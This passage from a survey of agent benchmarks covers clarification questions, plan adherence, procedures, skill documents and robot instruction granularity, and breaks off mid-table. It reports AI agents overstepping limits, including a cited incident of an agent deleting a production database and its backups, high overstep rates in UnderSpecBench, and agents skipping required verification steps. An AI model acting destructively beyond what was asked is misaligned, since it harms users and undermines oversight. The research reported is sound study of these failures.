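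Huang and colleagues estimate the value of answers by replacing the result of each run in which the agent asked a question with the average success rate of the same model and harness given the full instruction. Suppose an agent asks in 30% of its runs, and those runs succeed 10% of the time. If it succeeds 80% of the time with the full instruction, the estimated gain is 0.30 × (80 − 10) = 21 percentage points. The method assumes that one question gets the agent all the missing information and that the agent then works as well as if it had known from the start. The ICAE-Bench results suggest this is optimistic.

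Even so, the estimates show where questions could help. Questions add 24 points when the goal is missing but only about 7 when it is ambiguous, which fits *LHAW*'s suggestion that agents notice missing information more readily than vague wording. For constraints, questions add only about 3 points, since an agent that sees nothing blocking its work has little reason to ask.

The harness had a large influence. Agents running in NullClaw asked for clarification in 26.6% of runs with weakened instructions, compared with 8.5% to 10.7% in the other three harnesses. NullClaw's average success was 2.3 points below that of OpenAI's Codex harness, but it is estimated to be 6.4 points higher when users answer the agents' questions. Huang and colleagues also found that switching from the OpenClaw harness to NullClaw raised DeepSeek V4 Pro's success by 8.6 points and lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's by 8.1. Of the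 five models, the two GPT-5.6 versions did best with full instructions but worst with weakened ones. A ranking based on complete instructions may therefore be a poor guide for someone whose requests are incomplete.

### Guessing on live systems

An agent that guesses wrong about a company's servers can destroy data. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites an incident at PocketOS, where an agent reportedly working on a test system deleted the production database and its backups. The paper's benchmark, UnderSpecBench (July 2026), measures how often agents overstep when a harmless operations request is unclear.

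Ji and colleagues use 69 kinds of task, such as deleting old code branches or restarting a service, each based on a documented incident, security flaw or tool behaviour. They vary how clearly the instruction states the action, how precisely it identifies the target, and whether the target is on a contained system or a shared one where mistakes spread. This gives 32 versions of each task, or 2,208 in total. The environment and the correct action stay the same.

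The grader compares the system before and after the run. A safe success means the agent did what the user intended and nothing else. An agent oversteps if it changes the wrong thing or does something broader or more destructive than necessary.

| Harness and model | Safe success | Overstepped | Asked instead of acting |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode, DeepSeek-v4 | 36.8% | 46.3% | 1.7% |
| OpenCode, Codex-5.1-mini | 25.3% | 32.2% | 10.5% |
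| Claude Code, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 21.4% | 27.0% | 44.5% |
| OpenCode, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.8% | 27.9% | 38.3% |
| Codex, Codex-5.1-mini | 15.5% | 32.6% | 31.8% |

DeepSeek-v4 had both the most safe successes and the most oversteps, because it acted in 83% of runs and almost never asked. A benchmark that reported only success would rank it first. Agents overstepped in 55.8% to 67.8% of the runs in which they acted, depending on the model and harness.

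Unclear targets reduced safe successes the most. When the instruction named the target exactly, 67.9% of the runs in which agents acted were safe successes. With the vaguest references, such as "the old one" when several things are old, the figure was 8.6%. The possible harm hardly affected how often agents acted. They did so in 65.5% of runs on contained systems and 64.0% on shared ones.

Agents asked more often when the target was less clear, but not always when the action was vaguer. Claude Haiku 4.5 in Claude Code, for example, asked in 63.1% of runs at the second-vaguest level and 49.6% at the vaguest. Ji and colleagues suggest that an unclear target leaves an obvious question (which branch?), while a very vague request gives the agent nothing specific to ask about.

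They recommend harnesses with a dedicated tool for asking the user, because Codex-5.1-mini asked three times as often in Codex as in OpenCode. The table only partly supports this advice, since the model overstepped equally often in both. The extra questions therefore seem to have replaced safe successes and silent stops rather than harmful guesses. The agent might recover some of those successes if a user answered its questions, but this benchmark doesn't test that.

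The overstep rates may not apply to current products with their usual safeguards. Ji and colleagues turned off the confirmation prompts that many users see before an agent acts, and they did not test the strongest models of the time. But agents ignored the size of a possible mistake in all five combinations.

### Giving credit for a question or a refusal

An ordinary success rate measures only the final result, so an agent that guesses the alarm time correctly scores the same as one that asks. Guessing is also faster, and it may work nearly every time if the hidden answer is the usual choice.

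*EgoUseBench* (Chen, Yi and colleagues, 2026) uses this kind of scoring for web tasks that depend on video from a wearer's glasses. Some requests could refer to several objects in view, and the agent can ask which one the wearer means. It passes if the right item ends up in the shopping cart, whether or not it asked. Any first question on such a task, however badly worded, gets the same helpful reply. The pass rate therefore can't show whether the agent recognised the ambiguity or asked a good question.

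Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, leave three to five facts out of each of 300 coding and database tasks. They choose facts with so many possible values that an agent can't realistically guess them. They keep a task only if agents pass it at most 5% of the time without asking, and if at least one model comes close to 90% with all the answers supplied. The first check shows that the missing facts are necessary, and the second shows that the task is otherwise feasible.

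They also score the questions. Precision is the share of questions that address a real gap, and recall is the share of gaps that the agent resolves. Their combined score, Ask-F1, is low if either is low:

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

An agent that asks 50 questions and resolves four of five gaps has a recall of 80%. If only four of the questions are relevant, its precision is 8% and its Ask-F1 is 14.5%.

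On database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded 90.7% of the time when it was given all the facts and 39.3% when it had to ask for them. It resolved 61.2% of the gaps, but it still failed many tasks because a single unresolved gap fails the task. GPT-5.4 resolved 22.7%. Many of the gaps appear only after work has begun. When Trinh and colleagues took away Claude Opus 4.6's access to the database, it resolved 11% of them, so a test that allows questions only at the start would miss much of an agent's ability to ask for missing facts.

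Precision has a weakness too, because the simulated user calls every question outside the prepared list irrelevant, even sensible ones the designers didn't foresee. Still, agents clearly waste many questions. Of the 609 they asked in *PersonaCUABench*, 53% concerned something the user had already stated and 24% concerned an omitted requirement. *When Search Agents Should Ask* (2026) measures both how often a question is the right one and how often it then moves the task forward.

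A fair test also needs complete instructions, or an agent could do well by always asking. *CLEAT* (2026) trains agents to ask when information is missing. Its agent asked for clarification on 85.6% of the vague instructions, and it chose correctly whether to ask 83.95% of the time across vague and complete ones. Other methods that asked at similar rates differed considerably in how often they chose correctly.

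Whether a question is justified also depends on what the agent could have found out itself. *iPrefBench* (2026) gives phone agents a record of the user's past behaviour and separates missing details that the record reveals from those only the user knows. Telling agents to ask before acting raised their success rate but led to more unnecessary questions.

A simple additional safeguard would be to keep the same short instruction but vary the hidden answer between runs. For example, the user might want the alarm at 6 in one run, 7 in another and 8 in a third. An agent that always guesses 7 can pass only one of the three runs, while an agent that asks can pass them all.

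Refusals are harder to score because an agent that does nothing also does no harm. In UnderSpecBench, an AI judge sorts runs where the agent stops into questions, refusals and cases where the agent only planned or analysed, rather than treating them all simply as failures. A human reviewer agreed with 85 of 100 labels. To give credit for a justified refusal, a benchmark would also need tasks where stopping is correct, perhaps because the user can't be reached and the action can't be undone. It should pair each of these with a clear, authorised version that the agent ought to carry out. There is little evidence yet about whether agents would refuse the first kind of task and carry out the second, since none of the five combinations in UnderSpecBench refused in more than 2.5% of runs.

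## Giving the agent a plan: whether it follows it and when it helps

The most detailed instructions include a supplied plan, a correct or standard sequence of steps that the agent only has to carry out. Agents with such plans still fail often, for several reasons. Suppose the directions for the Saturday alarm tell the agent to tap Repeat before saving. An agent that skips this step is following instructions badly. One that tries to tap Repeat but hits the wrong part of the screen lacks a low-level skill. If the phone has an older clock app with no Repeat button, the plan is wrong. A plan can also conflict with how a model has learned to work, which may partly explain why some GraceBench models did worse with detailed steps.

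### Measuring compliance with a plan

The largest study of whether agents follow plans covers software repair. Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026), in *From Plan to Action*, analysed 21,120 runs of four models in the SWE-agent harness, on tasks from SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro. The harness normally gives the model a plan with four phases:

- navigation: find and read the relevant code
- reproduction: write a test that fails because of the bug
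- patching: edit the code
- validation: test the fix

Nothing forces the agent to follow this plan. The researchers ran the tasks with the standard plan, with no plan, with a reminder of the plan every five steps, and with five altered plans that dropped, added or reordered phases.

A program assigns each action to a phase, then calculates three scores. Coverage is the share of planned phases that appear in the run. Order is the largest number of phases that first appear in the planned sequence, divided by the number of phases in the plan. Fidelity falls when the agent does kinds of work that are not in the plan. It is the number of planned phases divided by the number of different phases in the plan and the run together. The overall score is their geometric mean:

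compliance = (coverage × order × fidelity)^(1/3)

An agent that writes a test before reading the code, then patches and validates, gets 1 for coverage, 0.75 for order and 1 for fidelity, for a compliance of 0.91. An agent that reads the code, patches it and submits gets 0.5 for coverage, 0.5 for order and 1 for fidelity, for a compliance of 0.63. Each missing phase counts against it twice, in both coverage and order. An agent that completes all four phases and also runs the project's existing tests scores 0.93, although running those tests is good practice, so a score below 1 doesn't always mean the agent did something wrong.

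With Devstral-small and DeepSeek-R1, successful runs followed the plan more closely than failed ones. With GPT-5 mini, failed runs followed it slightly more closely, though the difference could be chance. GPT-5 mini often skipped reproducing easy bugs and kept closer to the plan on hard ones, which it was also less likely to fix. Because difficulty affects both compliance and success, removing the plan is a better test of its value than comparing runs that followed it with runs that didn't.

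### What the plan and the reminders gained

All four models solved fewer tasks without the plan. The drop was small for Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini because they worked in much the same way without being told to. It was larger for the two DeepSeek models, especially R1, even though they had followed the plan less closely when they had it. Without the plan, the DeepSeek models mostly read the code, patched it and stopped. Liu and colleagues infer that a plan can guide an agent's decisions even when the agent skips parts of it.

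Reminding the agent of the plan every five steps raised success for all four models. Liu and colleagues credit the reminders with keeping agents from straying, for example into unrelated folders. Compliance with the plan rose only for DeepSeek-V3 and stayed about the same for the other three, so the reminders may have helped mainly by refocusing the agent on the bug.

Adding a step that might help a human developer could make an agent do worse. One altered plan told the agent to run the project's existing tests before reading any code and again at the end. Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini, which already ran such tests unprompted, did only slightly worse. DeepSeek-V3's results fell more, seemingly because the long test output led it to work on fixing the test environment instead of looking for the bug. Asking for a summary of the changes at the end hardly affected these three models, since the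 repair was already over.

Liu and colleagues also conclude that an incomplete plan does more harm than no plan. GPT-5 mini's results support this, because it solved many fewer tasks when the plan left out validation, which it uses to catch its own mistakes. DeepSeek-R1's results are weaker evidence. In 349 runs without the reproduction phase and 413 with the added summary, it wrote its commands in the wrong format until the harness ended the run. The change in the prompt somehow triggered these failures of low-level skill, which are weak evidence about the quality of either plan.

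The standard plan sometimes made the models less successful. Across the four models, 31 successes occurred only without a plan, even after repeated runs to screen out chance. In the cases the researchers inspected, the plan had led the model to write a faulty test for the bug and then keep changing its patch to pass that test. Without a plan, the model skipped the test and wrote a correct fix. Liu and colleagues warn that the model may have reproduced the fix from its training data.

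Agents don't reliably follow plans they have written themselves either. Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, had three models write a plan and then carry out the task one action at a time. Depending on the model, the agents completed their declared steps in order in 12% to 45% of runs on three benchmarks and 42% to 68% on a fourth, WebArena. This is a strict measure, since a single missed step counts as a departure from the plan. The agents followed longer plans less often. On the web benchmark Mind2Web, DeepSeek-V4 followed 73% of its shortest plans but only 6% of those with more than ten steps.

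Software that forces the agent to keep to the structure of its plan raised success from 48% to 92% on ALFWorld's simulated household tasks, and from 36% to 44% on SWE-bench Verified. Better plan-following may not explain all of the ALFWorld gain, because the approach that worked best there also gives the agent more chances by running several plans and keeping the most promising result.

### Supplying the plan to isolate execution

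If an agent fails even when given a correct plan, it can't have failed because it was unable to find one. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) uses this idea to study technical support. The agent can change a phone customer's account, but only the customer, played by GPT-4.1, can operate the phone, for instance to turn off airplane mode. In one condition, the agent receives the exact sequence of actions that will fix the problem, including those the customer must take.

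Without that plan, GPT-4.1 solved 34% of the tasks and o4-mini 42%. Both did better with it, but o4-mini improved more, which Barres and colleagues take as a sign that o4-mini makes better use of a plan. Much of the remaining difficulty probably lies in guiding the customer. Without a supplied plan, GPT-4.1 scored 18 points higher and o4-mini 25 points higher when they controlled the phone themselves than when they had to work through a customer. The simulated customer also caused some failures, making an error that ruined the task in three of 50 conversations the researchers checked.

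Barres and colleagues also wrote a more detailed guide to diagnosing each type of fault. It helped slightly when the agents had no exact plan, but lowered both models' scores when they had one. Each set of instructions was useful on its own, but Barres and colleagues suspect that the overlap between them confused the agents.

On live websites, agents failed most tasks even with a plan based on expert knowledge. *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (Aghzal, Stein and Yao, 2026) built plans for the 104 test tasks of Mind2Web-Live from the steps that human experts had marked as essential. With these plans, GPT-5-nano succeeded on 36.4% of tasks, Claude Haiku 4.5 on 29.2% and Gemini 2.5 Flash on 17.3%. About a third of GPT-5-nano's actions changed nothing on the page, and when it tried to go directly to a web address, the page didn't exist 32% of the time.

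Aghzal and colleagues conclude that low-level execution is the main bottleneck. The errors support this conclusion, but the plans left the agents more to work out than it implies. The plans averaged three steps, and the agents took about seven actions to carry them out. One step was to set the search criteria to Audi cars made between 1992 and 2015, but it didn't specify which menus to open. Some of the failures may therefore be small failures of planning. All three models are also small and cheap, so stronger ones might do considerably better with the same plans.

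In a separate test, the agents wrote their own plans and could revise them once after trying the site. The revised plans were less like the experts' plans, but the agents completed more of the planned steps and succeeded more often. Fitting a plan to what the agent has found on the page may matter more than matching an expert's outline.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) tests almost nothing but execution, because the model gets both the plan and all the necessary knowledge. The knowledge is a list of common words, each with a number. The plan is a sequence of those words, given one per turn, and the model looks up each word's number and adds it to a running total. If "cloud" is 40 and "tiger" is −15, the plan "cloud, tiger" should produce totals of 40 and then 25.

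Most of the models were nearly perfect on the first step. But when they had to answer without writing out their reasoning, even the best, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs by turn 15. The models did much better when they only had to look up numbers or only had to add them, so they were failing to repeat a simple task reliably.

If a model gets each step right with a constant probability *p*, and any mistake is final, its chance of finishing falls to 50% after this many steps:

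*H* = ln(0.5) / ln(*p*)

Raising accuracy per step from 99% to 99.9% increases *H* from 69 steps to 693, so a gain of less than one percentage point makes the feasible task ten times as long.

Real models did worse than this formula predicts because their accuracy fell as they went on. Sinha and colleagues edited the record of a model's earlier answers and found that the more errors the record contained, the more errors the model made next. Larger models had the same weakness, but models trained to reason before answering did not. With reasoning, and with all the words supplied at once, GPT-5 could complete 2,176 steps with at least 80% accuracy, compared with 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

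### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

The best-known experiment with a supplied plan uses the Tower of Hanoi, a children's puzzle in which the player must move a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2^*n* − 1 moves for *n* disks, which is 255 for eight disks and 1,023 for ten.

Apple's *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) asked reasoning models to write out every move in the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. They solved small versions but began to fail at around eight disks. The researchers then put the solution algorithm in the prompt, so the models only had to carry it out. Performance did not improve, and the failures began at about the same size. The same happened with Checker Jumping. The researchers concluded that reasoning models have a limited ability to follow logical procedures.

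Sinha and colleagues interpret the result differently. They argue that supplying the algorithm didn't help because the models already had the plan, since they followed it correctly for many moves before making a mistake. Even if accuracy per move stays constant, success can seem to drop suddenly as disks are added. A model that gets 99% of moves right would solve the seven-disk puzzle 28% of the time, the eight-disk puzzle 8% of the time and the ten-disk puzzle almost never.

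But that explanation is incomplete, because *The Illusion of Thinking* also reports that models sometimes made their first mistake earlier in the sequence when the puzzle had more disks. With a constant error rate, adding disks shouldn't make the first mistake come earlier, so the size of the puzzle must have affected the models in some other way.

A second objection is that the test demanded too much output. *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) describes a preliminary test in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5 wrote a short program to print the solution for 15 disks. The full solution has 32,767 moves, but the models produced accurate programs in under 5,000 tokens. This is good evidence that they knew the algorithm, but weaker evidence against Apple's conclusion, which is about models that have the algorithm and must carry out each step themselves.

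Whether output limits can explain failures at eight disks depends on how the model writes its answer. At ten tokens a move, listing all 255 moves once takes about 2,550 tokens, well within the limits. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) describes roughly quadratic growth, because the format requires the full list of moves at each step. Repeating the growing list after every move would take about 326,000 tokens. But *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) notes that the models wrote much less when they could not solve a puzzle. They stopped before they were cut off, though they may have done so because they expected to run out of room.

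Much of the remaining disagreement is over whether carrying out a known procedure counts as reasoning. In practice, the failure was in executing the procedure, and an agent that can run code can easily avoid it by writing a program to make the moves.

Models have also become able to follow procedures for longer since Apple's test. GPT-5's 2,176 steps on the word-and-number task exceed the 2,047 moves needed for an 11-disk Tower of Hanoi. The tasks differ, since adding numbers doesn't require the model to track disks and pegs, but the result shows that a failure at 255 moves in early 2025 was not a fixed limit on how long a language model can follow a procedure.

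### Handing over a procedure one step at a time

Many organisations already have standard operating procedures that tell staff how to do work such as classifying dangerous goods or checking a new business customer. SOP-Bench turns such procedures into tasks for agents. In *One Step at a Time*, Schabert and Peters (2026) used it to compare giving an agent the whole procedure at the start with giving it the same text in steps, each supplied only after the agent had reported finishing the previous one.

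A run counted as adherent if the agent used at least half of the expected tools. In the table, "backed success" means a correct answer in an adherent run. Each cell lists the result with the whole procedure, followed by the result with single steps.

| Model | Adherent runs | Backed success | Change in all correct answers, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 8B | 76% / 95% | 61.0% / 67.5% | +2.3 |
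| DeepSeek V3.2 | 86% / 97% | 78.6% / 79.0% | −2.5 |
| GLM 5 | 92% / 99% | 84.8% / 82.0% | −4.7 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 95% / 99% | 85.5% / 83.8% | −3.8 |

Ministral, the smallest model, gained the most from receiving the procedure one step at a time. It follows long instructions poorly and often skipped steps when given the whole procedure, but it could usually carry them out when it received them separately. However, about two thirds of its 6.5-point gain in backed success came from answers that would have been right anyway but were now supported by the required checks.

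The stronger models gave slightly fewer correct answers when given one step at a time. Their losses were largest where the procedure branches, because an agent that sees only the current step can't look ahead to the options. Averaged over the four models, backed success fell by 21.6 points in video classification but rose by 39.8 points in detecting faked web traffic, where agents had often ignored the written procedure. Delivering the steps separately also cost two to three times as much.

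Sometimes the steps are themselves requirements. A bank checking a business customer needs the verification to have taken place, even if the agent's answer is correct. When agents had the whole procedure for this task, 31% to 49% of their correct answers came from runs that had skipped the prescribed verification tools. With single steps, the share fell to between 0% and 8%. Grading only the final answer misses these failures.

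The gains in adherence are less certain for the two strongest models. When a run counts as adherent only if it uses every expected tool, giving steps one at a time lowered adherence from 87% to 84% for GLM 5 and from 89% to 83% for Kimi K2.5. The comparison may also slightly favour giving steps one at a time, because Schabert and Peters used records from step-by-step pilot runs to correct the procedures, then tested the agents on the same tasks.

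One of those corrections shows that a faulty plan does more harm when the agent can't see all of it. The customer-service procedure told the agent to consider escalating a case before checking whether it was already resolved. In the pilot, agents shown only single steps scored 14 points lower than agents shown the full procedure. Reversing the order of the two checks reduced the gap to four points.

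How the procedure was written mattered more than how it was delivered. DeepSeek V3.2 gave correct answers on 60.8% of tasks with the original procedures and 82.6% with a formal rewrite, when given the whole procedure in both cases. The rewrite names the exact tool for each step, but it also gives decision thresholds and instructions for unusual cases. Some of that is information about what counts as a correct result, so the 22-point gain doesn't come only from clearer steps.

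### Principles or a checklist

A supplied plan can also be a reusable document that explains how to do a type of work, which developers call a skill. *Skill Availability and Presentation Granularity in Large-Language-Model Agents* (Xu and Wu, May 2026) is a controlled study of 30 tasks from the SkillsBench benchmark. Xu and Wu rewrote the experts' skill documents at several levels of detail, and an audit checked that each version kept the essential content. Two models tried each task five times with each version.

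| Skill document | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.3% | 26.0% |
| Experts' original | 67.3% | 50.7% |
| Principles and decision rules | 58.0% | 52.0% |
| General procedure | 61.3% | 44.0% |
| General procedure and one worked example | 62.0% | 45.3% |
| Step-by-step checklist | 58.7% | 45.3% |

Adding any of the documents raised success by 18 to 36 points. The level of detail made much less difference. GPT-5.5 did about equally well with principles and with a checklist. DeepSeek V4-Flash did 6.7 points worse with the checklist, but that difference could be chance. Xu and Wu suggest that detailed instructions may duplicate or restrict the planning DeepSeek already does, but they did not test this. With 30 tasks, the study could reliably detect only differences of at least about 8 to 16 points, so a smaller benefit from checklists remains possible.

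The documents contain constraints and local conventions as well as procedures, so an agent without one may fail because it doesn't know a rule. The large gain from having a document therefore doesn't show that the models can't plan. Comparing principles with checklists is a better test of the value of detailed steps, because every version was meant to contain the same knowledge.

### Incomplete and wrong guidance

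Real guidance goes out of date, leaves things out and contains mistakes. *Beyond Blind Following* (Fu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) presents MIRAGE, a benchmark that keeps the agent's goal clear and fixed while damaging the guidance or changing the environment so that correct guidance no longer applies. Every task remains solvable. The table shows success rates for GPT-4.1 mini in three simulated settings. A dash marks a combination the researchers did not test.

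| Guidance | Finding a route | Cooking | Dungeon game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 85% | 98% | 70% |
| Steps or facts missing | – | 96% | 48% |
| Vague | – | 94% | 52% |
| Out of date | 65% | 91% | 42% |
| Wrong | 72% | – | 12% |
| None | 30% | – | 16% |

The damage depended heavily on the task. In cooking, the model could usually make up for poor guidance. In the game, where a wrong recipe produces no usable weapon, it did slightly worse with wrong guidance than with no guidance. The other four models did better with wrong guidance than with no guidance. Llama-3-70B, for example, won 22% of its games with the wrong guidance and 0% without any, presumably because the rest of the guide was still useful.

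Some failures came from following the guidance too closely. Under the guide for one cooking task, the agent had to harvest corn at the farm, but the corn wasn't ripe. The agent saw that the guide didn't apply, but when it found corn in the shop, it still refused to buy it because the guide required corn from the farm. In a navigation task, the guide's landmarks for a turn were some green firs and red bushes. It was now winter and snow covered both, so the agent didn't recognise the place and walked straight past. A test that measured only compliance would count the first agent's refusal as correct.

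Missing steps were more harmful on websites. On a copy of the discussion site Reddit, GPT-4o completed 86.7% of tasks with correct guidance, 37.1% when the guidance skipped steps and 11.4% with no guidance. When Fu and colleagues removed half of the steps at random, success was sometimes lower than with no guidance. An agent may try to carry out the remaining steps even though they no longer connect, instead of finding its own way as it would have to without a plan.

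Warning the agent that its guidance might be flawed, and showing it an example of recovery, had mixed results. In the cooking tasks, success rose from 48% to 60% when ingredients were missing from storage, but fell from 65% to 58% when the guidance was correct, because the agent began treating it as unreliable. The warning didn't help when a route gave the wrong number of squares to walk, an error that is hard to spot until the agent is already in the wrong place.

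## Robots trained on coarse and fine instructions

Most of the studies so far changed the instructions given to an agent that was already trained. With robots, researchers can also choose how detailed the instructions are during training. Many robots learn by imitation, from demonstrations that pair camera images and an instruction with the right movements. Roboticists call the resulting model a vision-language-action policy, or policy for short.

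In *Mini-BEHAVIOR-Gran*, published in April 2026, Huang and colleagues trained separate policies on fine, medium and coarse instructions for the same household tasks. The policies trained on fine and coarse instructions did well, and those trained on medium instructions did worst. The coarse-instruction policies may have done better than the medium ones because they inferred the task from the picture. Other robot studies have tested for this by blanking or swapping the instruction.

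### Merging small steps into larger ones

The benchmark has 20 household tasks in a simple grid world, from opening packages (about 10 steps) to setting up candles (about 165). Each instruction starts as a set of if-then rules about features of the world, such as whether the robot is holding the rag (*H*), whether the rag is soaked (*S*) and how many shoes are dirty (*N*). The most detailed rules usually take a single action each. One of them covers soaking the rag:

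{*H*, not *S*} → {*S*}

To make a coarser instruction, Huang and colleagues replace a run of rules with one that keeps only the starting situation and the progress made by the end. Picking up the rag, soaking it and wiping a shoe become:

{*N* > 0} → {*N* decreases}

The merged rule is to reduce the number of dirty shoes if any shoe is dirty. Merging keeps the goal but leaves out intermediate steps, so the rule no longer mentions the rag. Experts reviewed the merged rules, and planning software checked that these still led to the goal.

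At each step, an instructor program reads the state of the simulator, picks the rule that applies and gives it to the robot as a sentence.

### Measuring detail by width

Comparing levels of detail across tasks requires a common scale. Counting how many times the rules have been merged doesn't provide one, because some tasks split into many trivial steps and others hardly split at all. Word count also barely separates the levels here, since fine instructions average 41 words and coarse ones 34.

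Huang and colleagues use width, a measure from research on automated planning. The width of a rule is the largest number of features that an agent must track together on the best route from the rule's condition to its effect. If that route takes at most one action, the width is 0. An instruction has the width of its widest rule.

Suppose a single instruction asks the robot to clean two shoes and put the rag on the floor:

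| Stage | Features to track together | Width |
|---|---|---|
| Walk to the rag | Distance to the rag | 1 |
| Carry the rag to the sink | Holding the rag, distance to the sink | 2 |
| Soak the rag | Holding the rag, tap on, at the sink | 3 |
| Clean the first shoe | Holding the rag, rag soaked, distance to the shoe | 3 |
| Clean the second shoe | The same three, and the first shoe still clean | 4 |
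| Put down the rag | Both shoes clean, holding the rag | 3 |

The instruction has a width of 4, the largest number in the table. With *k* shoes, the robot must track three features while cleaning the last one, and also keep the other *k* − 1 shoes clean:

*w* = 3 + (*k* − 1) = *k* + 2

An instruction to clean five shoes has a width of 7, while an instruction to clean one has a width of 3. Asking for the shoes one at a time therefore keeps the width of each instruction at 3, however many shoes there are.

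Huang and colleagues trained policies on all levels together and tested whether an instruction's width or its number of words, objects or action verbs best predicted success. They grouped the runs by how many instructions the robot received, so that long runs didn't distort the comparison. Only width had a consistent relationship with success, which was lower for wider instructions in every group. The correlation between width and success averaged 0.22 in magnitude, compared with less than 0.08 for the number of words and for the number of objects. The correlation for action verbs was positive in some groups and negative in others.

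Width is still a weak predictor of success, since a correlation of 0.22 accounts for only about 5% of the variation (0.22² ≈ 0.05).

### The U-shaped curve

Huang and colleagues next sorted each task's instructions into thirds by width and trained a separate policy on each third. When they tested each policy at the level it was trained on, success was high with fine instructions, lowest with medium ones and higher again with coarse ones. They found this U-shaped pattern in all three policy designs they tried, which differ in how they generate actions.

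Each point on the curve comes from a different policy, so the curve doesn't show a level gap. A policy trained on an equal mix of levels is better evidence of how one agent responds to instructions of varying detail. It succeeded 42.7% of the time at width 0, 38.4% at width 1, 40.8% at width 2 and 28.6% at width 3. Its success rate was fairly flat through width 2 and then dropped, with no recovery at the wide end.

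With narrow instructions, the robots tended to get stuck in loops on long tasks, undoing their earlier progress, whereas with wide instructions they tended to freeze.

### Guessing the instruction from the picture

Success falls as instructions get coarser but then recovers. Planning difficulty alone would not explain the recovery, because success would keep falling if wider instructions were harder to plan for. Huang and colleagues suggest that success recovers because coarse instructions are easier to guess from the scene. In a room with dirty shoes, for example, the fine instruction could be to walk to the rag, pick it up or soak it. If all three are equally likely given the picture, a guess is right a third of the time. The coarse instruction in all three cases is to reduce the number of dirty shoes, so a guess is always right.

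To check this, they trained a separate model to predict the instruction from the picture alone. Its prediction error (measured as cross-entropy) was 0.078 for fine instructions, 0.063 for medium ones and 0.047 for coarse ones.

*APT* (2026) gives a mathematical reason why this could lead a policy to ignore the text. Let *a* be the action, *v* the picture, *ℓ* the instruction and *H* the uncertainty about one thing given another. Then:

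0 ≤ *H*(*a* | *v*) − *H*(*a* | *v*, *ℓ*) ≤ *H*(*ℓ* | *v*)

The middle part is how much the instruction helps to predict the action. It can't exceed the uncertainty that remains about the instruction once the policy has seen the picture. If the picture is almost enough to infer the instruction, a policy that ignores the text can do nearly as well in training, and *APT* argues that training tends towards this simpler solution.

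Huang and colleagues then removed the instructions at test time. Success fell by 36.3 points for policies trained on fine instructions and by 20.0 points for those trained on coarse ones. The coarse-trained policy succeeded 15.6% of the time when given only the overall goal, against 12.8% with no language. Huang and colleagues conclude that this policy had not learned to use language deeply.

The results support a weaker conclusion, because the coarse-trained policy wasn't working from the picture alone. Removing the text lowered its success rate by 20.0 points to 12.8%, so it must have started at about 33% and lost around three fifths of its success. Most of that loss also occurred when the goal statement replaced the regular instructions. The policy may have been relying on the instructor's updates about what to do next, or it may have coped badly with an unfamiliar kind of sentence.

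Huang and colleagues measured how much attention each policy gave to text and images when choosing an action. The share going to text fell between medium and coarse instructions in 23 of 32 layers in the diffusion design, which refines a batch of actions over several passes. It fell in only four layers in the design that produces actions one after another, and in nine in the design that produces them all at once. All three designs had the U-shaped curve, so a shift of attention away from the text can't fully explain it.

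### Transfer between levels and mixed training

Policies trained on coarse instructions could use finer ones, but policies trained on fine instructions could rarely use coarser ones. The table shows success by how broad the test instruction was. The weighted mixes drew 60% of their training instructions from one level of detail and 20% from each of the other two.

| Training instructions | Width 0 | Width 1 | Width 2 | Width 3 |
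|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine only | 34.9% | 16.9% | 10.8% | 1.0% |
| Medium only | 12.2% | 22.0% | 11.7% | 0.0% |
| Coarse only | 26.3% | 33.3% | 32.9% | 22.9% |
| Equal mix | 42.7% | 38.4% | 40.8% | 28.6% |
| Mostly fine | 50.2% | 53.3% | 48.8% | 34.3% |
| Mostly coarse | 55.7% | 52.2% | 50.8% | 37.1% |

The fine-trained policy's success rate fell from 34.9% to 1.0% as the instructions became coarser, while the coarse-trained policy's stayed between 22.9% and 33.3%. Huang and colleagues explain this by saying that changes in wording have little effect on a policy that relies mainly on the image. This fits the results of Arumugam and colleagues, whose models had no image input and transferred poorly from fine to coarse commands and from coarse to fine.

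All the mixed policies beat all the single-level ones at every width in the table. Their success also fell more when the text was missing, which suggests that varied instructions made them rely more on it. Huang and colleagues recommend the mostly fine mix as the best compromise between success and use of language, though the mostly coarse mix succeeded slightly more often at three of the four widths.

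Training on a mix of coarse and fine instructions also helps robots with continuous movements, which the grid world leaves out. In *FineVLA*, Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared goal instructions averaging 9 words with descriptions averaging 97 words that specify details such as which arm to use and where to grip. In a simulation of two-armed robots, their strongest set-up succeeded on 71.8% of the easier tests after training on goals alone, 78.3% after training on detailed descriptions alone and 86.8% after training on equal parts of both. On a real robot, the average scores out of 100 were 49.9, 54.4 and 62.7.

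This curve is an upside-down U, lowest at the extremes. It doesn't contradict Huang and colleagues' result, because its horizontal axis shows the proportion of detailed instructions in training rather than the level of detail. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled. The detailed dataset for that set-up contains 5,872 selected demonstrations and the goal-level dataset contains all 86,662, so changing the mix may also change which movements the robot learns from.

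The best proportions of coarse and fine instructions also differ between studies. *Multi-Granularity Language-Guided Imitation Learning via Instruction Decomposition* (2026) got its best results with 60% coarse instructions, 10% fine and 30% that combined the two. Success fell noticeably without the fine-only instructions.

### Blank instructions

In *When Vision Overrides Language*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) ran tasks with no instruction, as the ALFRED researchers did. They used LIBERO, a popular set of simulated tasks for a robot arm. Each cell gives success with the normal instruction, then success with none.

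| Policy | Spatial tasks | Object tasks | Long tasks | Goal tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
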